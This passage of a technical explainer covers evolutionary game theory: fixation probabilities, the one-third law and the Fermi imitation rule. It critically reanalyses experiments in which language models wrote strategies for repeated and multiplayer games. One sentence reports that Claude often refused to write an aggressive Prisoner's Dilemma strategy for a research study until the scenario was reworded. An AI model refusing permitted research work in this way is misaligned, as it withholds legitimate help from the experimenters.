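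*x** = (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*).

In an infinite population, A always dies out if it starts below this share. In a finite population, A can cross it by chance. Under the one-third law, a single A agent in a large population with weak selection takes over with a probability above 1/*N* if *x** is below one third. This condition is equivalent to *a* + 2*b* > *c* + 2*d*, meaning that A earns more than B when A makes up a third of the population. Traulsen and Hauert's intuition is that, during an invasion, the newcomer's type on average meets its own kind in a third of its interactions and the other type in two thirds.

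Nowak and colleagues also give the exact weak-selection condition for smaller populations. For 12 agents it is 10*a* + 23*b* > 13*c* + 20*d*. With the usual payoffs, Tit-for-Tat meets this condition against constant defection only if matches last at least four rounds. With three agents, matches must last at least 11 rounds, because helping one of only two competitors hurts the helper's own chances. Very large populations are also unfavourable if selection strength stays fixed, since a rare newcomer has little chance of reaching the break-even share. Intermediate sizes give a lone reciprocator its best chance relative to drift.

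The law holds under several other replacement rules too, according to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), but it has conditions that experiments easily break:

- Selection has to be weak relative to population size, with *N* times *w* far below 1. Under strong selection, *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) notes, the criterion for stability becomes that of an infinite population.
- The population size has to stay constant. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that no similar rule may hold where it varies, as it does when agents can starve.
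- There can be only two types. With three, a type's chance of takeover can also depend on the ratio of the other two, as Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations*, show.

The fixation formula, by contrast, holds at any selection strength and population size, provided there are two types and no mutation.

### Strategies written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

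Willis and colleagues used the Moran process in their 2025 experiment to find out whether populations of language-model agents end up aggressive or cooperative. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under each of three attitudes (instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral).

The experimenters also varied the prompt. The default prompt describes the game, and the model writes a strategy for it. The "refine" prompt adds a step in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer. The "prose" prompt describes the game as a different situation, such as a trade negotiation, and the model writes a strategy in those terms before adapting it to the game. In an early version of the "prose" prompt about academics sharing findings, Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy, so the experimenters changed the setting to commercial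 engineering.

GPT-4o converted every strategy into computer code, so the evolutionary part took little computation. Querying a model for every move would have been impractical because all 66 pairs among the 12 agents play 1,000 rounds before each replacement. The one run that the paper illustrates took 29 generations, or about 1.9 million rounds.

The strategies mostly matched their instructions. Under the default prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% to 30% of moves, depending on the opponent. Its cooperative and neutral strategies typically opened by cooperating and then played something close to Tit-for-Tat, so they almost always cooperated with one another. The table shows each attitude's average points per round under this prompt.

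| Opponent (GPT-4o, default prompt) | Aggressive agent earns | Cooperative agent earns | Neutral agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

When an aggressive agent meets a cooperative one, the aggressive agent scores 2.09 and the cooperative agent scores 1.55. Two cooperative agents score 3.00 each, and two aggressive agents score 1.81 each. An agent therefore scores higher when it matches its opponent's attitude, so a population made up entirely of either attitude resists a lone newcomer of the other.

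With only these two attitudes, the break-even share of cooperative agents is 22%. This is below one third, so by the one-third law selection favours a lone cooperative newcomer. But the law gives only the direction of the effect, and only for weak selection. The experiment set fitness equal to total payoff, for which the full formula for 12 agents gives the newcomer an 8.6% chance of taking over, barely above the 8.3% expected without selection.

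For each combination of model, prompt, starting population and noise, Willis and colleagues ran the process 100 times and recorded which attitude took over. With noise, each player's move had a 10% chance of switching to the opposite one. The populations began with either four agents of each attitude (4:4:4) or eight aggressive agents and two with each of the other attitudes (8:2:2).

| GPT-4o, default prompt | Ended aggressive | Ended cooperative | Ended neutral |
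|---|---|---|---|
| 4:4:4, no noise | 14% | 53% | 33% |
| 4:4:4, noise | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| 8:2:2, no noise | 66% | 19% | 17% |
| 8:2:2, noise | 59% | 20% | 21% |

The figures for 8:2:2 without noise add up to 102%, so at least one is misprinted.

### Reading the outcomes against the starting share

Two thirds of the GPT-4o populations that began with an aggressive majority ended entirely aggressive. Aggressive agents held eight of the 12 places at the start, so they would have taken over in 67% of runs even if payoffs had made no difference. With the payoffs above, all three attitudes earn almost exactly the same in an 8:2:2 population. From the balanced start, aggressive agents took over in 14% of runs, well below the 33% expected if payoffs had made no difference.

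A result of 60% aggressive from an 8:2:2 start is therefore below the neutral benchmark of 67%. Selection worked against aggression, even though most runs ended with it. Comparing the outcome with the starting share shows which attitude has the advantage, but the 60% itself may matter more to someone worried about a market that is already mostly aggressive.

With more runs, smaller differences from the neutral benchmark become meaningful. Near 67%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 runs and 2 points with 500, so a result of 60% is well below neutral with 500 runs but could easily be due to chance with 100. All 12 of Willis and colleagues' results from 8:2:2 starts fall below 67%, but any one of those between 59% and 66% could be due to chance.

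When cooperative and neutral agents behave almost identically, as GPT-4o's do, selection favors neither, and which attitude remains depends on drift. The split between 53% cooperative and 33% neutral runs is then weak evidence about the model. The share of runs that end aggressive is more informative.

Noise also makes the percentages harder to interpret. It lowers the payoff from cooperation, because accidental defections provoke retaliation. Two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative agents earned 2.99 points a round from each other without noise and 2.07 with it. In most conditions, aggressive agents also took over in more runs when noise was present. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, since an opponent can't be sure that a defection was deliberate. But in their results with noise, the aggressive attitude earned less than the other two against nearly every kind of opponent.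 Aggressive takeovers can become more common simply because noise narrows the payoff differences, which moves every attitude's takeover rate closer to its starting share. A low rate of aggressive takeovers would therefore rise even if noise gave aggression no advantage. The results demonstrate that noise favours aggression only where the takeover rate rises above the starting share.

### The same test on newer models

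Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 runs per condition. From balanced starts without noise, cooperative was the most common outcome in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Neutral was the most common in the other two, in one case by four runs.

A firmer result is that aggressive agents took over less often than the neutral 33% in all 12 combinations, at rates from 2% to 27%. From 8:2:2 starts without noise, their takeover rate was also below 67% in all 12, although Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose prompt, at 65%, was within sampling error of that figure. These results contrast with Willis and colleagues' 2026 experiment on groups of up to hundreds of agents, in which newer models made outcomes worse.

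In this extension, each company's model converted its own strategies into code, so a model that codes badly could appear more or less aggressive than the strategies it wrote. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) removed this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini convert all the strategies. The study covered four models from Chinese laboratories: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over under the default prompt in all three studies.

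| Model | 4:4:4, no noise | 4:4:4, noise | 8:2:2, no noise | 8:2:2, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neutral benchmark* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
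| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |

Without noise, aggression is at a disadvantage or close to neutral for every model. With noise, the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max are clearly above the benchmark from both starting populations, so selection favours aggression. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the same pattern under the prose prompt, with 40% and 77%. The first of the two 2026 studies counts only two of its 12 noisy 8:2:2 results as above 67%, but its table contains a third, 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro under the prose prompt, which is within sampling error of neutral.

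Among the Chinese models, cooperative outcomes came first in only six of 12 combinations. Zúñiga Bolívar then had DeepSeek V4 convert about a tenth of the strategies again. The new conversions changed the leading attitude in five combinations and raised the count from six to nine, but every change was between cooperative and neutral. The share of aggressive outcomes under the default prompt moved by at most four percentage points. The count of cooperative "wins" is therefore too unstable to rank models. *Not a Monolith* also compares its six with nine of 12 for the Western models, but the first study's corrected figure is ten.

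That correction was needed because two of the strategy sets for Gemini 3.1 Pro contained 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. Completing the sets changed the leading attitude under the refine prompt from neutral to cooperative.

### How much the simulation adds to the payoffs

For Qwen3-Max, the payoffs predict the outcomes closely. Under the default prompt and without noise, its aggressive strategies never cooperated, so any match involving an aggressive agent gave both players about 1 point per round, and every other match gave 3. With *i* non-aggressive agents among 12, each of them scores 3(*i* − 1) + (12 − *i*) = 2*i* + 9 per round across its 11 matches, and each aggressive agent scores 11. Cooperative and neutral agents behave alike in this case, so they can be treated as one type, with payoff ratio γ_*i* = 11/(2*i* + 9). The fixation formula then predicts that aggressive agents take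 over in 1% of runs from 4:4:4 and 20% from 8:2:2. The simulations gave 1% and 19%.

The same calculation with GPT-4o's payoffs predicts 21% and 61%, compared with 14% and 66% in the simulations. Differences of this size are unsurprising with 100 runs.

Once the payoffs are known, the evolutionary runs therefore add little information about the model. A designer with 12 agents and three attitudes could even skip the runs and calculate each attitude's chance of takeover directly, because such a population has only 91 possible compositions. Wang and colleagues show how to do this for three types by solving a system of linear equations.

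More runs also don't reduce the largest source of uncertainty, which is the choice of strategies. All 500 runs in a condition use the same 25 strategies per attitude, and another 25 from the same model might earn different payoffs. Zúñiga Bolívar therefore limits the conclusions to the strategies tested. A designer who can make more model queries should generate several independent sets of strategies and compare their outcomes.

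### What the design excludes

An attitude that dies out cannot return, so each run shows only which attitude takes over first, and that depends strongly on the starting numbers. If occasional mutation brought lost attitudes back, the starting numbers would eventually stop mattering. Traulsen and Hauert show that the product of all the γ values is the ratio between the two types' chances of taking over when each starts with a single member. When mutation is rare and equally likely in both directions, this is also the ratio of the time the population spends in each uniform state. For Qwen3-Max without noise, the population would spend about 700 times as long with no aggressive agents as with only aggressive agents. For GPT-4o, it would be entirely aggressive about 30% of the time, whether it began at 4:4:4 or 8:2:2.

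Without mutation, drift alone would eventually make a population uniform, so a population that becomes entirely cooperative is not in itself evidence that selection favoured cooperation.

New strategies cannot appear within an attitude either. Agents draw from the same 25 strategies throughout, and are as likely to draw an unsuccessful one in the last generation as in the first. Willis and colleagues chose this design to measure the typical effect of an instruction, without selection among the strategies written under it. It also makes the results easier to interpret, because the model writes nothing after the start and so cannot gradually make the strategies more cooperative. Any change in the shares of the attitudes must come from selection or drift.

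A drawback of this rule is that agents cannot improve their strategies. In practice, users whose aggressive agents lose money might rewrite the prompt but keep it aggressive. Results with the refine prompt give some idea of how much this could matter. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies once, aggressive takeovers from the 8:2:2 start without noise rose from 12% to 59%. The rewritten aggressive strategies cooperated far more often and earned nearly as much as the cooperative ones, so there was little difference in payoff for selection to act on. A final population labelled "aggressive" may therefore behave quite cooperatively, and experimenters should report how often agents cooperate as well as which label won.

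## Copying a better-paid peer, and how strongly payoff counts

Under pairwise comparison, agents do not die or reproduce but may switch to another agent's type. The usual version, the Fermi rule, takes its name from a function in physics and has three steps:

1. The program picks an agent *i*, whose payoff is π_*i*.
2. It picks another agent *j* at random, whose payoff is π_*j*.
3. Agent *i* takes over the type of agent *j* with probability

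*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_*j* − π_*i*))).

Some programs update one agent per generation in this way, and others update all of them at once. The selection strength β determines how strongly the payoff gap affects the probability of copying. The table gives this probability for payoffs from 0 to 1, where the largest possible gap is 1.

| How much more the other agent earned | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
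|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

An agent copies a peer with the same payoff half the time, whatever the value of β. Agents also sometimes copy peers who earn less. At β = 1, an agent with the highest possible payoff would copy one with the lowest possible payoff with probability 0.27. At β = 0, payoffs have no effect, and only drift and mutation remain. When β is very large, an agent copies almost anyone who earned more and almost nobody who earned less, so only the order of the payoffs matters, as in top-fraction selection.

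A value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the payoffs. In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) found that one way of reasoning took over their population completely once β reached 0.4, in a game with payoffs of up to 25.6. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the same selection pressure would require a β of about 10.

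### What small differences add up to

Even a slight bias in copying, such as a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.5, accumulates over generations. Suppose that a share *x* of a large population belongs to type A, which always earns Δ more than type B, and that every agent makes one comparison per generation. B agents who meet an A agent switch slightly more often than A agents who meet a B agent, so the share of A grows by about *x*(1 − *x*)βΔ/2 per generation when βΔ is small. With Δ = 0.1, type A takes about 350 generations to grow from 10% to 90% of the population at β = 0.25, about 90 at β = 1 and just over 20 at β = 4.

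The fixation formula for the Moran process also applies when one agent updates at a time, except that the ratio γ becomes e^(−β(π_A − π_B)). At β = 1, a lone newcomer with a constant advantage of 0.01 takes over a population of 12 with probability 8.8%, compared with 8.3% under neutral drift. In a population of 512, its chance is 1.0%, five times the neutral 0.2%. The same β can therefore mean weak selection in a small population and strong selection in a large one.

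Changing β can also change which strategy is most common in the long run. Wu, García and colleagues (2013) studied this effect in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*. With two strategies and the Fermi rule, the same strategy is more common at every β. With three strategies, the ranking changed at least once as β varied in about a quarter of their randomly generated two-player games, and this share rose quickly as they added strategies. Even when the ranking is the same under very weak and very strong selection, it can differ at intermediate values of β. In one public goods game, cooperators who punish defectors were the most common under weak selection, but defectors overtook them under moderate selection.

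### The rare-mutation approximation

Wu and colleagues, like many theorists, simplified their calculations by assuming that mutation is very rare. A mutant's type then either takes over the population or dies out before the next mutant appears, so the population never has more than two types at once. It spends nearly all its time with everyone having the same type, and occasionally moves from one such uniform state to another.

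When mutations are very rare, theorists can make the mathematics much easier by tracking only uniform states, in which every agent has the same type. A population of 512 agents with six possible types has about 300 billion possible compositions, but only six uniform states. For each pair of types, theorists compute the chance that a single mutant of one type takes over a population of the other. These chances determine how often the population moves between uniform states, and therefore how much time it spends in each. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) cites a theorem by Fudenberg and Imhof that justifies this shortcut.

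The mutation rate must be lower in larger populations for the approximation to hold. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) gives a threshold of 1/(*N* ln *N*) for a single population of *N* agents, which is 3.4% for 12 agents, 0.2% for 100 and 0.03% for 512. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, note that the approximation often remains accurate at higher rates. It is least reliable when two types can coexist, with each doing better when it is rare. Neither type then disappears quickly, so further mutants arrive while the population is still mixed.

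Wrongly assuming that mutation is rare can change a study's main conclusion. In the public goods games of *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (2009), rare mutation allows cooperation only if players may decline to take part, but moderate mutation can produce high levels of cooperation even when participation is compulsory. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* does not rely on this assumption. It uses a mutation rate of 1% and computes the population's behaviour for all 5,151 ways of dividing its 100 agents among three strategies.

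Experiments in which a language model writes something new for every newcomer are far outside the approximation's range. In Vallinder and Hughes's Donor Game, half the population receives a newly written strategy each generation. The approximation also needs a fixed list of types, and strategies written in free text don't have one.

### 512 users and three models

In a 2026 experiment, Willis and colleagues applied the Fermi rule to a population of 512 simulated users, each with an AI assistant. A user's type has two genes, the assistant's model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and its attitude (Collective or Selfish).

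Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, a total of 9,216, and then converted them into code. The prompts used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" or "opportunistic" and "self-interested", so that no attitude depended on a single word. Each game lasts 20 rounds. Players learn only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so they cannot single out a defector or build a reputation.

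Each generation has four steps:

1. The program forms random groups of 4 or 64 until every agent has played four games. It adds up each agent's payoffs and scales the total to between 0 and 1.
2. Every agent compares itself with one other under the Fermi rule, with β = 1.
3. Each gene mutates with a probability of 0.25%.
4. Any agent whose model or attitude has changed draws a new strategy from the matching set of 512.

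An agent that keeps its type also keeps its strategy, so a good strategy tends to last. But it can't spread, because an agent that switches to another agent's type draws a strategy from the whole set instead of copying that agent's strategy. With two genes per agent, about 2.6 mutants appear in every generation, roughly 16 times the threshold for the rare-mutation approximation. Willis and colleagues simulated the population directly, with 100 runs of 2,000 generations for each game and group size.

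#### The games

The Public Goods Game doubles all contributions and divides them equally, as described earlier. The other two games are new here.

In the Collective Risk Dilemma, each player keeps one unit or contributes it to prevent a disaster. If at least half the group contributes, everyone receives 2 units, so contributors end the round with 2 and the others with 3. If too few contribute, contributors end with nothing and the others with 1. A player gains by contributing only when the group would otherwise be one contribution short, and the player's payoff then rises from 1 to 2. The group does best when exactly half contribute, because further contributions are wasted.

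In the **Common Pool Resource** game, players harvest a stock that regrows, such as a forest. With *n* players and a stock *S*, a restrained player takes *S*/2*n* and an intensive one takes *S*/*n*. If *R* is what remains and *K* is the maximum stock, the next round starts with

*R* + 2*R*(1 − *R*/*K*),

up to the maximum. Four players start with a stock of 16. If all show restraint, they take 2 each, and the remaining 8 regrow to 16. If one harvests intensively, 6 remain and regrow to 13.5. If all four do so, the stock is gone for good. It also dwindles towards zero if two of the four harvest intensively in every round.

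#### Results at the standard selection strength

The table shows the average over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the lowest total the game allows and 100% the highest.

| | Public Goods | Collective Risk | Common Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective share, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective share, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
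| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues conclude that imitating successful users leads to poor outcomes in large groups. Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini users make up 65% of the population in the Public Goods Game and 80% in the Collective Risk Dilemma. In the Common Pool game, Selfish Claude users are the largest group, at 38%.

Mutation switches attitudes equally often in both directions, so the Collective share would average 50% if payoffs made no difference. The share exceeds 50% only in the Common Pool game with groups of 4. In the Public Goods Game with groups of 4, selection still lowers the Collective share, but less than in large groups.

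The welfare figures are not comparable across games. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, the lowest total occurs when the group falls one contribution short, because all contributions are then wasted. A group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24%, so the reported 23% indicates almost complete defection, as 4% does in the Public Goods Game.

In the Public Goods Game, welfare equals the share of moves that are contributions. Players in groups of 4 contributed 65% of the time, although 40% of users were Collective. Even if the Collective users always contributed, the Selfish ones must have contributed in at least 42% of their moves. In groups of 64, the contribution rate was 4% and 11% of users were Collective, so Collective users mostly defected too.

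### Changing the selection strength

Willis and colleagues repeated the experiment with β at 0.25 and 4. Each cell gives the results for β = 0.25, 1 and 4, in that order.

| Game and group size | Collective share | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Public Goods, 4 | 53% → 40% → 18% | 71% → 65% → 49% |
| Collective Risk, 4 | 26% → 18% → 24% | 67% → 57% → 56% |
| Common Pool, 4 | 61% → 56% → 12% | 83% → 91% → 94% |
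| Public Goods, 64 | 23% → 11% → 4% | 19% → 4% → 1% |
| Collective Risk, 64 | 24% → 9% → 3% | 26% → 23% → 24% |
| Common Pool, 64 | 36% → 19% → 6% | 24% → 15% → 8% |

Large groups have fewer Collective users and lower welfare than small ones in every comparison, so that conclusion does not depend on β, but the size of the Collective share does. In the Public Goods Game with groups of 4, the Collective share falls from a slight majority at β = 0.25 to less than a fifth at β = 4. Reporting only the first result could make the two attitudes seem evenly matched, while reporting only the second could make selfishness seem the clear winner.

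The share of Collective agents can fall as β rises even if they earn no less than before. If they earn Δ less than Selfish agents, imitation lowers their share by about *x*(1 − *x*)βΔ/2 per generation, and mutation raises it by 0.0025(1 − 2*x*). For the Public Goods Game with groups of 64, these effects balance at the reported shares if Δ is about 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03 at the three values of β. A small and fairly steady disadvantage is therefore enough to explain the fall from 23% to 4%. An agent that contributed in every round would have a disadvantage of 0.33, which again suggests that the Collective agents had mostly stopped contributing.

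The ranking of types also changes with β, as the work of Wu and colleagues would suggest for six types. In the Collective Risk Dilemma with groups of 4, Selfish Claude users are the most common type at β = 0.25, with 33% against 22% for Selfish GPT users. At β = 4, Selfish GPT users lead by 59% to 12%. Experimenters therefore have to report results for several values of β to say which model imitation favours.

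#### Why welfare can rise as the Collective share falls

In the Common Pool game with groups of 4, the Collective share falls from 61% to 12% as selection strengthens, yet welfare rises from 83% to 94%. This happens because selection acts on the choice of model as well as on attitude. Gemini users, Collective and Selfish combined, make up 56% of the population at β = 0.25, 84% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 4. Stronger selection replaces Collective users of other models with Selfish users of Gemini, whose strategies achieve good welfare in this game at this group size with any mixture of attitudes.

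The instruction to be "Selfish" produces different strategies from each model. Gemini's Selfish strategies are far more likely than those of the other models to cooperate in the first round. When four players using these strategies meet, cooperation can start and last.

A separate test of the strategies would not have revealed this. Willis and colleagues measured how each strategy responds to all 5,461 possible histories of a seven-round game with three opponents. In the Common Pool game, Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated 12% of the time, less often than Claude's (28%) or GPT's (15%). But three quarters of the histories lead up to the final round, when Selfish strategies almost always defect, and many would rarely occur in play. The average therefore gives little weight to the opening moves that determine how a game develops.

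Another exception is the Collective Risk Dilemma with groups of 4, where the Collective share rises from 18% to 24% between β = 1 and β = 4, mainly because the share of Collective GPT users doubles from 9% to 18%. This may be because only two contributors are needed, so when most players refuse to contribute, a user who does contribute is more often decisive.

### Does group selection explain the small-group result?

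Willis and colleagues attribute the higher Collective shares in small groups to group selection. Random sorting sometimes produces a group made up entirely of Collective agents. If such groups do much better than the rest, Collective agents can spread even when they usually earn less than the Selfish agents in mixed groups. When 40% of users are Collective, a Collective agent is in an all-Collective group about 6% of the time with groups of 4, and practically never with groups of 64.

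This mechanism works only if agents adjust to what others do. Suppose Collective agents always contribute in the Public Goods Game and Selfish agents never do. In randomly formed groups, both types meet the same number of contributors on average. A contributor gets back only *k*/*n* of its own unit, so in groups of 4 with *k* = 2, it earns on average half a unit less per round than a Selfish agent, however well the all-Collective groups do.

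The result changes if Collective agents contribute in the first round and continue only if everyone else contributed too. In a mixed group, a Collective agent loses half a unit in the first round and then stops contributing. In an all-Collective group, it earns an extra unit in each of the remaining 19 rounds. If *x* is the Collective share, Collective agents come out ahead when

19*x*³ > 0.5,

which requires a share of about 30%. In groups of 64, where the first-round loss is 0.97 units, the condition becomes 19*x*⁶³ > 0.97, which requires about 95%. Gemini's Collective strategies in the Public Goods Game resemble this rule. Those of Claude and GPT are more tolerant and typically continue if at least one of three opponents contributed.

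#### What more games per generation can test

With only four games per generation, some agents earn a lot because they happen to land in good groups. Willis and colleagues describe this variation as the signal on which group selection acts. They tested its importance by raising the number of games to 16, which averages out much of the luck. The results hardly changed. In groups of 4, the Collective share stayed at 40% in the Public Goods Game, rose from 18% to 19% in the Collective Risk Dilemma and fell from 56% to 54% in the Common Pool game. Welfare changed by at most two percentage points.

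The small-group result therefore doesn't depend on a few lucky agents. But the test cannot show whether all-Collective groups cause the result, because playing 16 games instead of four doesn't change the average share of an agent's games that are in such groups, so the condition 19*x*³ > 0.5 stays the same.

The test was also unlikely to find an effect at β = 1. At that value, the copying probability rises almost in a straight line with the payoff gap, so gains from good luck and losses from bad luck nearly cancel out, and average payoffs determine the outcome. At β = 4 the relationship is much more curved, so luck could make a difference, but Willis and colleagues ran the 16-game version only at β = 1.

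#### What else changes with group size

Smaller groups also give each agent a stronger self-interested reason to cooperate. In the Public Goods Game, more of each contribution returns to the contributor, and in the Collective Risk Dilemma, one player's contribution is more likely to decide whether the group reaches its target.

The difference is largest in the Common Pool game. If one of four players harvests intensively for 20 rounds while the others show restraint, it collects only about 46 units instead of 40, because it depletes the stock it depends on. In a group of 64, it collects about 79 instead of 40, because it barely affects the stock. A single defection is also much more noticeable in a group of four, so strategies that respond to the number of cooperators deter it better in the smaller group.

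These incentives could raise cooperation in small groups even if no group ever consisted entirely of Collective agents. Their effect can't be separated from that of group selection using the published tables. A designer could separate the two in the Public Goods Game by raising the multiplier *k* from 2 to 32 in groups of 64, which restores the half-unit return of the small groups, or by keeping groups of 4 but putting at least one Selfish agent in each. If the Collective share stayed high, all-Collective groups would not be the explanation.

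### Do people imitate in this way?

The agents in this experiment represent users, so the Fermi rule is partly a claim about human behaviour. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) placed human players on a virtual grid, where each interacted only with immediate neighbours, and measured how they changed strategy. Players changed strategy spontaneously, without imitating anyone, more often than many models assume.

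Spontaneous changes correspond to mutation, so this finding is evidence that the rare-mutation approximation doesn't describe people well. It also raises doubts about the 0.25% mutation rate in Willis and colleagues' experiment. Their robustness checks vary β and the number of games but not the mutation rate, and *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* shows that a higher rate can increase cooperation. A higher rate would also pull the Collective share towards 50%, whatever the payoffs. The evidence about people is indirect, however, because choosing a move in a laboratory game is different from choosing an AI model.

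Imitation requires knowing other people's payoffs, which users may not know. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* contrasts imitation with rules based on self-evaluation, in which people judge only their own results. The paper proposes experiments that control which information people see, or record which information they ask for, to find out when they use each kind of rule. A user who tries another assistant because they are dissatisfied with the first is evaluating their own results, so the Fermi rule, which compares their payoff with a peer's, does not describe the switch.

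Even a player with full information may do badly by copying a successful peer. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* argues that pairwise imitation is less plausible when one player's best strategy would not work well for another, for example because they deal with different partners. It instead uses introspection dynamics, in which players revise their own strategies without copying anyone. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, all users play the same game against partners from the same population, so what works for one works on average for the others. A user whose assistant negotiates rents has less reason to copy one whose assistant books freight, and an experiment with such users would need a rule that allows for this.

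## Copying neighbours on a network

In Willis and colleagues' simulations, users could copy anyone in the population. An experimenter can instead place agents on a network, where each agent plays only with its neighbours and copies only them. Copying puts identical strategies next to each other, so cooperators tend to have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do and receive more help. This effect, which theorists call network reciprocity, does not require agents to remember or recognise anyone, or to punish defectors.

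Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, worked out when this advantage outweighs the cost of cooperating. In their game, a cooperator bears a cost *c* for each of its *k* neighbours, and each neighbour receives a benefit *b*. An agent with *i* cooperating neighbours earns *bi* − *ck* if it cooperates and *bi* if it defects.

They compare three replacement rules, which have almost the same effect in a well-mixed population:

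- **Death-birth updating.** The program removes an agent at random. The neighbours compete to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves, with chances proportional to fitness.
- **Imitation updating.** The program picks an agent at random. The agent keeps its own strategy or takes over a neighbour's, with chances proportional to fitness.
- **Birth-death updating.** The program picks an agent from the whole population in proportion to fitness, and a copy of it replaces a random neighbour.

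### A ring of agents

The simplest network is a ring, in which every agent has two neighbours. Suppose *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and a long row of cooperators meets a long row of defectors.

| Agent | Inner cooperator | Edge cooperator | Edge defector | Inner defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Inner cooperators earn the most, but the edge defector earns more than the cooperator next to it. Only the border between the rows can move, and which way it moves depends on which payoffs the rule compares.

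Under death-birth updating, if the edge defector is removed, an edge cooperator with 1 point and an inner defector with 0 compete for the empty place. If the edge cooperator is removed, the competitors are an inner cooperator with 4 points and an edge defector with 3. The cooperator is more likely to win in both cases, so the row of cooperators tends to grow.

Under birth-death updating, the border between cooperators and defectors moves only when one of the two agents at the border replaces the other. The defector there has 3 points and the cooperator has 1, so the defectors tend to advance.

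Imitation updating also counts the payoff of the agent that may switch. When the edge defector updates, the neighbouring cooperator has 1 point, against the defector's own 3 and the inner defector's 0, so the defector has less than a one-third chance of switching to cooperation. When the edge cooperator updates, the neighbouring defector has 3 points, against the cooperator's own 1 and the inner cooperator's 4, so the cooperator has slightly more than a one-third chance of switching to defection. The defectors therefore tend to advance here too.

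On a large ring with weak selection, cooperators need a benefit-to-cost ratio above 2 under death-birth updating and above 4 under imitation. The ratio of 3 in this example is therefore high enough under death-birth updating but not under imitation.

### The thresholds for *k* neighbours

Ohtsuki and colleagues extended these results to large regular networks, in which every agent has the same number of neighbours. They count cooperation as favoured if, compared with drift, a lone cooperator takes over more often and a lone defector takes over less often. The last column of the table applies their results to agents with four neighbours and a benefit five times the cost.

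| Rule | Cooperation is favoured if | *k* = 4, *b*/*c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | *b*/*c* > *k* | Favoured, since 5 > 4 |
| Imitation | *b*/*c* > *k* + 2 | Not favoured, since 5 < 6 |
| Birth-death | Never | Not favoured |

The derivation starts from how strongly cooperators cluster. When selection is weak, the mixture around each agent settles long before the population's overall make-up changes much. Let *q_CC* be the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates and *q_CD* the chance that a defector's neighbour does. Ohtsuki and colleagues find that

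(*k* − 1)(*q_CC* − *q_CD*) = 1.

An agent with *k* neighbours has *k* − 1 besides the one at the contested place, and a cooperator therefore has on average one more cooperator among them than a defector has. With *k* = 4 and a quarter of the population cooperating, half of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with one sixth of a defector's.

Suppose that a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place next to both of them, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. The previous occupant gave both the same amount, so it can be ignored. Among its other three neighbours, the cooperator has on average 1.5 cooperators and earns 1.5 × 5 − 4 = 3.5. The defector has on average 0.5 and earns 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. In general, the cooperator earns *b* − *ck* more than the defector, which gives the death-birth threshold.

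Under birth-death updating, the two competitors are each other's neighbours. The defector now benefits from the cooperator it is competing with, so both have 1.5 cooperating neighbours. The defector earns 7.5 and the cooperator 3.5. The gap is always *ck*, so a larger benefit cannot close it.

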